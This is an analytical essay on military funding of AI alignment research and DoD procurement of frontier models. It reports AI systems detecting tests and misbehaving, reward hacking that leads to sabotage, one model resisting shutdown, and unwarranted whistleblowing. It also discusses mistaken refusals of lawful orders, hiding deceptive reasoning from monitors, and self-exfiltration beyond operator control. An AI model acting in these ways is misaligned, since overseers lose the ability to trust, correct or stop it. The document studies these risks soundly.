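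A system with the wrong goal may also pursue it consistently and resist correction, whereas ordinary mistakes are more likely to be scattered and noticed. For example, a poor logistics program might waste some fuel on many routes, while a misaligned one that had learned to keep delivery times short might cancel every trip to the units that were hardest to reach.

DARPA's concern in AI Forge that a model may recognise when it is being tested is realistic. CNAS reports that Anthropic's September 2025 model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed signs of suspecting a test in more than 80% of cases on some evaluations, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal features associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

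Military buyers could make models harder to check. Suppose a procurement office reads a model's written reasoning from 1,000 tests and rejects any model that mentions deceiving its operator more than five times. A developer could remove the tendency to deceive, or could train the model not to write about it. Either model would pass, and the second option is probably easier.

An office could also ban a useful training method by mistake. Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks sometimes behave badly in other situations too, including by sabotaging work. CNAS describes research in which Anthropic told a model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but this no longer led to bad behavior elsewhere, apparently because the model hadn't learned to associate cheating with breaking rules. Developers could then address the cheating itself through instructions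 when the model was in use. An inspector who knew only that the company had told a model it could cheat would probably object.

The effect of military money on alignment depends on whether the people spending it understand the research. In a paper supported by Coefficient Giving, CNAS recommends that agencies hire people who do. It also recommends that they pay for foundational alignment research through NSF, DARPA and IARPA, because competition leads companies to neglect it.

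CNAS gives another reason for the military to fund its own research. Companies usually train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless. An intelligence officer may need a model that withholds information from people without clearance, and a commander may need one that helps deceive an enemy or plan an attack. The model must do these things only when an authorised person asks. Training a model to do this is harder than training it never to deceive anyone, and the companies' existing methods may not be enough.

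This partly supports AE Studio's argument, because the military needs alignment research that the market may not supply. But some safety researchers wouldn't want this research to succeed, or would worry that a model trained to deceive on command might start to deceive unprompted.

### Would more reliable weapons do less harm?

One opponent, who described their position as strongly anti-war, compared AICRAFT to an oil company recruiting at an environmental conference. On this view, a more reliable military system is better at doing harm, and researchers who improve it share responsibility for that harm.

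Vaiana replied that AICRAFT was basic research, in the 6.1 budget category, and that NSF's grants were in the same category. NSF doesn't use DoD's codes, but he meant that the work was meant to produce knowledge, not a weapon. If so, an objection to AICRAFT should apply equally to civilian-funded alignment research, since an army can read a published paper whoever paid for it.

This is a fair reply to someone who objects only to the results. It's less convincing to someone who objects to the sponsor's influence, since Widder and colleagues found that DoD can ask for military relevance even in basic research. It also conflicts with AE Studio's main argument, that researchers should take part because the military needs alignment for the systems it will field. Taking part can make military AI safer only if AICRAFT's results end up in those systems, and in that case the critic's worry about weapons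 is reasonable. The two claims are consistent only if the results are general enough to help everyone, so that the military benefits as a hospital or bank would.

It's also unclear that greater reliability increases harm. Suppose an army makes 100 drone strikes a year and 10 hit the wrong target. Safety research then cuts the error rate to 4%. With the same number of strikes, only four hit the wrong target, but if commanders trust the drones more and order 300 strikes, 12 do. Errors rise above the original 10 only if the army makes more than 250 strikes a year.

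Even this calculation leaves out what the army would have done instead. Fewer civilians might die if the extra 200 strikes replaced artillery fire on the same towns, but more would die if the strikes were attacks that nobody would have ordered before. The critic also counts the people the army meant to hit.

Rosenblatt cites precision-guided weapons as a success of military research, because guidance systems went from million-dollar prototypes to affordable parts, and guided weapons work far better than unguided ones. Historians could study whether that made attacks less deadly to bystanders or simply more common. Neither side in the AICRAFT dispute cited evidence on this question.

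Whether military needs and AI safety goals coincide also depends on the kind of research. A method that makes a drone stop when it is unsure has few offensive uses, while the attack tools from DARPA's SABER programme could be used against an enemy's drones.

### Obedience and good conduct

The same critic argued that aligning AI with a military isn't enough, and that AI should have firm moral principles, such as peace and lawful behaviour. A supporter of the project called this a wish rather than a technical proposal, saying that nobody can make a model good by writing "be good" in its training objective.

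According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), leading AI companies already write long documents that set out whom a model should obey and what it must never do, and then train models to apply them. It is uncertain how well either principles or obedience will hold under pressure, and researchers have no reliable way to instill either in a model.

CNAS uses "alignment" narrowly, for systems that pursue their intended objectives. DoD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office defines it as a measure of whether models "represent human preferences or values in their behaviors and outputs". The office's definition seems compatible with the critic's view, though it doesn't specify whose values count.

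The two sides also agree that some orders should be refused. Military law requires soldiers to refuse plainly unlawful orders, such as an order to attack an ambulance carrying wounded people, and a drone that refused such an order would be following the same rule. They disagree about lawful orders that a pacifist would consider wrong, and a military customer will not buy a model that refuses those.

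Refusing unlawful orders also has a practical drawback. Suppose a model receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are unlawful, and judges 99% of each kind correctly. It refuses nearly all the unlawful orders but also about 100 lawful ones, so about 10 of every 11 refusals are mistakes. Some of those mistakes could get soldiers killed. A commander might accept this many mistaken refusals from a model that selects targets but not from one that schedules ambulances.

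A model with strong principles might report wrongdoing as well as refuse to take part in it. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as a possible form of misalignment. A model that found signs of an illegal strike in a database might email a journalist, and it might have misread the database. Developers could instead train it to refuse openly, explain why and take no secret action. That would satisfy much of the critic's demand while letting the operator know what the model was doing. It would not help if the model gave its explanation to the people who had ordered the crime.

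### Would the military build it anyway?

AICRAFT's defenders also argued that if alignment researchers refuse military money, DoD will still build AI systems, but with help from fewer and less able people, so the systems will be less safe. In their view, refusing would make the researchers feel better about themselves but make the world more dangerous.

The first part is almost certainly true, given DoD's request for $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control. But the argument is a poor guide for an individual. If one of AE Studio's six chosen researchers had declined, the company could have taken the seventh on its list. Suppose the sixth researcher's idea would have added 10 units of safety and the seventh's 9. The sixth researcher's choice would then have changed the total by only one unit, so the argument gives a researcher little reason either to join or to stay out.

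A refusal by most of the field would matter more, because AE Studio would have to go much further down its list. It might also change what the military does, though the defenders assume it wouldn't. That depends on how easily DoD can find the same skills elsewhere. General engineering skills are fairly easy to find, but AE Studio set up AICRAFT because alignment researchers are scarce, and people with scarce skills can sometimes bargain over how others use their work.

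The defenders also assume that funded safety research gets into the systems that soldiers use. If it doesn't, researchers who take part give up whatever influence they could have had by refusing, without making weapons any safer.

### How far safety research has travelled

One AE Studio method, GRAM, is at least available to the government. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the technique, which AE Studio developed with researchers at Anthropic. GRAM trains a language model so that each kind of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a particular type of weapon, collects in its own module. The operator can then switch modules on or off.

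Four such modules would allow 16 combinations, and a company could offer them all from one model instead of training 16. The researchers found evidence that a model with a module switched off behaves much like one never trained on that kind of data. The models they tested had 50 million to 5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Anthropic has not applied the method to the models it sells.

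The method suits both safety researchers and the military unusually well. A company could switch off the module containing knowledge of dangerous viruses for the public and leave it on for a government laboratory that develops vaccines. But the method leaves open who should be trusted to control access, and a military that wanted the module for another purpose could use it just as easily.

AE Studio lists GRAM as "awardable" on a marketplace run by the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. This status means officials can consider it for a contract, but it doesn't mean anyone has bought it.

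Another university project has reached test pilots. Engineers from a Stanford laboratory and the U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School evaluated an AI "copilot" that helps a pilot diagnose problems in an emergency, according to Stanford Report's *Stanford researchers, Air Force partner to test AI copilots* (2026). Most research on explanation and robustness has not yet been publicly tested with the people who would depend on it. The Air Force would still have to do much more before ordinary crews could use the copilot.

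### The Army's GUARD project

In January 2026 the Army funded GUARD (Generative Unwanted Activity Recognition and Defense), a tool that is close to safety research in both purpose and method. GUARD is separate from DARPA's GARD programme. The Army wants it to find unpredictable behaviour in autonomous systems and produce a "risk profile" for each, according to DefenseScoop's *Army moves to assess AI’s ‘unpredictable behaviors’ and safeguard autonomous systems*. The money goes through a management company, Advanced Technology International, to Battelle, a research organisation, and could reach about $6.3 million if the Army exercises every milestone.

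The software is supposed to turn a system's behaviour into a graph of inputs, actions and events. Engineers can then look for dangerous sequences before, during and after a field test.

Suppose a drone heads for its base when it loses its radio link, and lands immediately when its battery is low. Each rule is sensible alone, but a drone that loses its link could turn for home, run low on power over a motorway and land in traffic. If the drone responds to 20 such conditions, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Testers couldn't realistically fly all of them, but a program could follow every path through the graph and list those that end badly, and the testers could then fly the worst 30.

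The quality of the result would depend on the quality of the graph. For a neural network, the software has to infer the rules, so the project draws on research into explaining networks. If the network relies on whether there is dirt under a vehicle, and the graph has no entry for dirt, the software will miss every failure that dirt causes.

DefenseScoop reports that the award notice also lists launchers, mobile containers and customised warheads, with parts to "tune lethality". It isn't clear how these items relate to GUARD or how much of the money is for the software. AICRAFT's opponents could cite the award as a strong example of safety research and weapons development under one agreement.

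GUARD is the best public evidence that a military service will pay for this kind of safety tool close to the point of use. The Army tied it to field tests and expected to award further contracts without competition if the prototype succeeded. At that stage, the tool had not yet been built.

DoD's central office for AI seemed less far along. When DefenseScoop checked the office's web page on AI assurance in January, it contained only the words "coming soon". This is weak evidence of the office's progress, since officials may have had guidance that they shared only internally. DefenseScoop also noted that the Pentagon's office for operational testing had just updated its manual, and that it described tracking safety and unexpected behaviour in autonomous systems as a "major shift". A programme office that follows that manual would have reason to want a tool like GUARD.

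### The models DoD has already bought

In the summer of 2025, DoD gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop uses of their most advanced models. Each ceiling is about 32 times that of the Army's GUARD agreement. These purchases are a better test of AE Studio's argument than any research grant, because DoD was buying the systems it most wanted to use and had the chance to demand evidence of alignment first.

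DoD doesn't seem to have published any test results from before the awards, so it's hard to tell what evidence it demanded. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Hegseth to question the award to xAI, partly because the company's model, Grok, had given inaccurate and offensive answers. CNAS notes that Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025, the same month as its contract, showed a strong tendency to ignore instructions and resist being shut down. DoD may have run its own tests in private, and the contracts may have allowed it to choose a different model later.

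In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told DoD to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on policy for advanced AI. It also told the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before buying them, including commercial models for classified networks. Congress would have had less reason to order this if DoD had already had a common way to vet the models. DoD signed the contracts before Congress asked for the tests, which is the reverse of the order AE Studio's argument predicts.

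CNAS thinks such tests should include what safety researchers call control evaluations, in which a red team pretends to be a misaligned model. The team gets whatever access the model would have, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and tries to cause harm without setting off the safeguards. This way, the agency doesn't have to find out whether the model is misaligned. If the red team can steal a file in 12 of 20 attempts, the safeguards need work whatever the model's goals are.

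CNAS also recommends buying from at least two independent developers, partly so that one model can check another. If one model takes 50 harmful actions and the checking model misses 10% of them, five get past. But if both models learned the same harmful behavior from the same training data, the checker might approve all 50. Buying from two developers therefore improves checking only to the extent that their models fail in different ways.

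These checks would matter most for models that can hack. Such a model might copy itself to an outside computer, where its operators could no longer change it or turn it off. CNAS points out that military and intelligence agencies are likely to deploy the models with the strongest offensive hacking skills, so they may face this danger first. Although DoD would face it partly because it had asked for those skills, its interests here are almost identical to those of safety researchers, because neither wants a hacking tool that nobody controls.

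CNAS expects more pressure to remove limits on AI models as they improve. So far agencies have limited what a model can do, for example by letting it recommend a plan but not carry it out. A more capable model is more useful with fewer limits, so each improvement gives commanders a new reason to remove one. If that is right, demand for alignment research should grow, because lack of trust will become the main obstacle to using AI. However, commanders could remove the limits without waiting for the research, and the department's January strategy suggests that some of its leaders would.

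### The dispute with Anthropic

The clearest conflict between a supplier's safety rules and the military's wishes came in early 2026. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us or Kill Innocent People* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to agree to a contract unless DoD promised not to use the company's technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons that kill without human control. DoD accused the company of trying to dictate how the country fights its wars.

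In late February, the AI newsletter writer thezvi warned in *AI #157* that the Pentagon was close to taking one of two extreme measures, and thought either would badly damage national security. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain threat. *Reason* reported that the label would have forced companies such as Amazon, Google and Nvidia to cut business ties with Anthropic. Anthropic sued, and in late May the two sides were still in court and in private negotiations.

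CNAS attributes the dispute partly to different views about how to handle unreliable or misaligned models in military use. That explanation fits Anthropic's condition on autonomous weapons much better than its other condition. Someone who objects to autonomous weapons because today's models make too many mistakes could change their mind if the models improved. Research like AI Forge's might eventually resolve that disagreement, or at least narrow it to what error rate is acceptable.

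Surveillance is different because a more reliable model doesn't answer the main objection to mass surveillance, which would apply even if the model made no mistakes. A model that reads 300 million people's messages and wrongly flags 1% of those people makes three million errors. Better research might reduce that to 3,000, but the improvement would also make the programme more attractive to a government that wanted one.

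DoD's argument also deserves weight. Emil Michael, the under secretary who spoke for it, complained in March that the military depended on "this one provider who wants to insert their policy preferences". Unlike a company, an elected government is accountable to voters for how it fights. A commander who relies on a model for planning also needs to know that the supplier won't withdraw it partway through. Anthropic's supporters can reply that every supplier may decide what to sell, and that the law governing AI surveillance was written before the technology existed.

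Reason, a libertarian magazine, proposes building limits into the models. The AICRAFT critic, whose politics are very different, wanted much the same thing. Reason compares such limits to encryption, which protects messages without relying on a government's promise not to read them. The comparison isn't exact, because encryption rests on mathematics that engineers understand well, while a model learns to refuse through training, which someone with a copy of its weights may be able to undo.

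The episode is also relevant to the claim that the military will get AI even if a company refuses to supply it. CNAS cites a statement by OpenAI, dated 28 February, on its own agreement with DoD. Anthropic's chief executive had published his company's position two days earlier. So DoD could find another supplier quickly, though the dates don't show that OpenAI accepted the terms Anthropic had refused. But Michael's complaint about depending on one provider suggests that the refusal caused the military some difficulty.

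AE Studio expects military demand to reward companies for alignment, and it may well reward them for reliability. But DoD threatened to cut off one of its most safety-minded suppliers from that company's largest business partners over two limits on use. The threat may have harmed other suppliers too, because any company considering similar limits would have had to take it into account.
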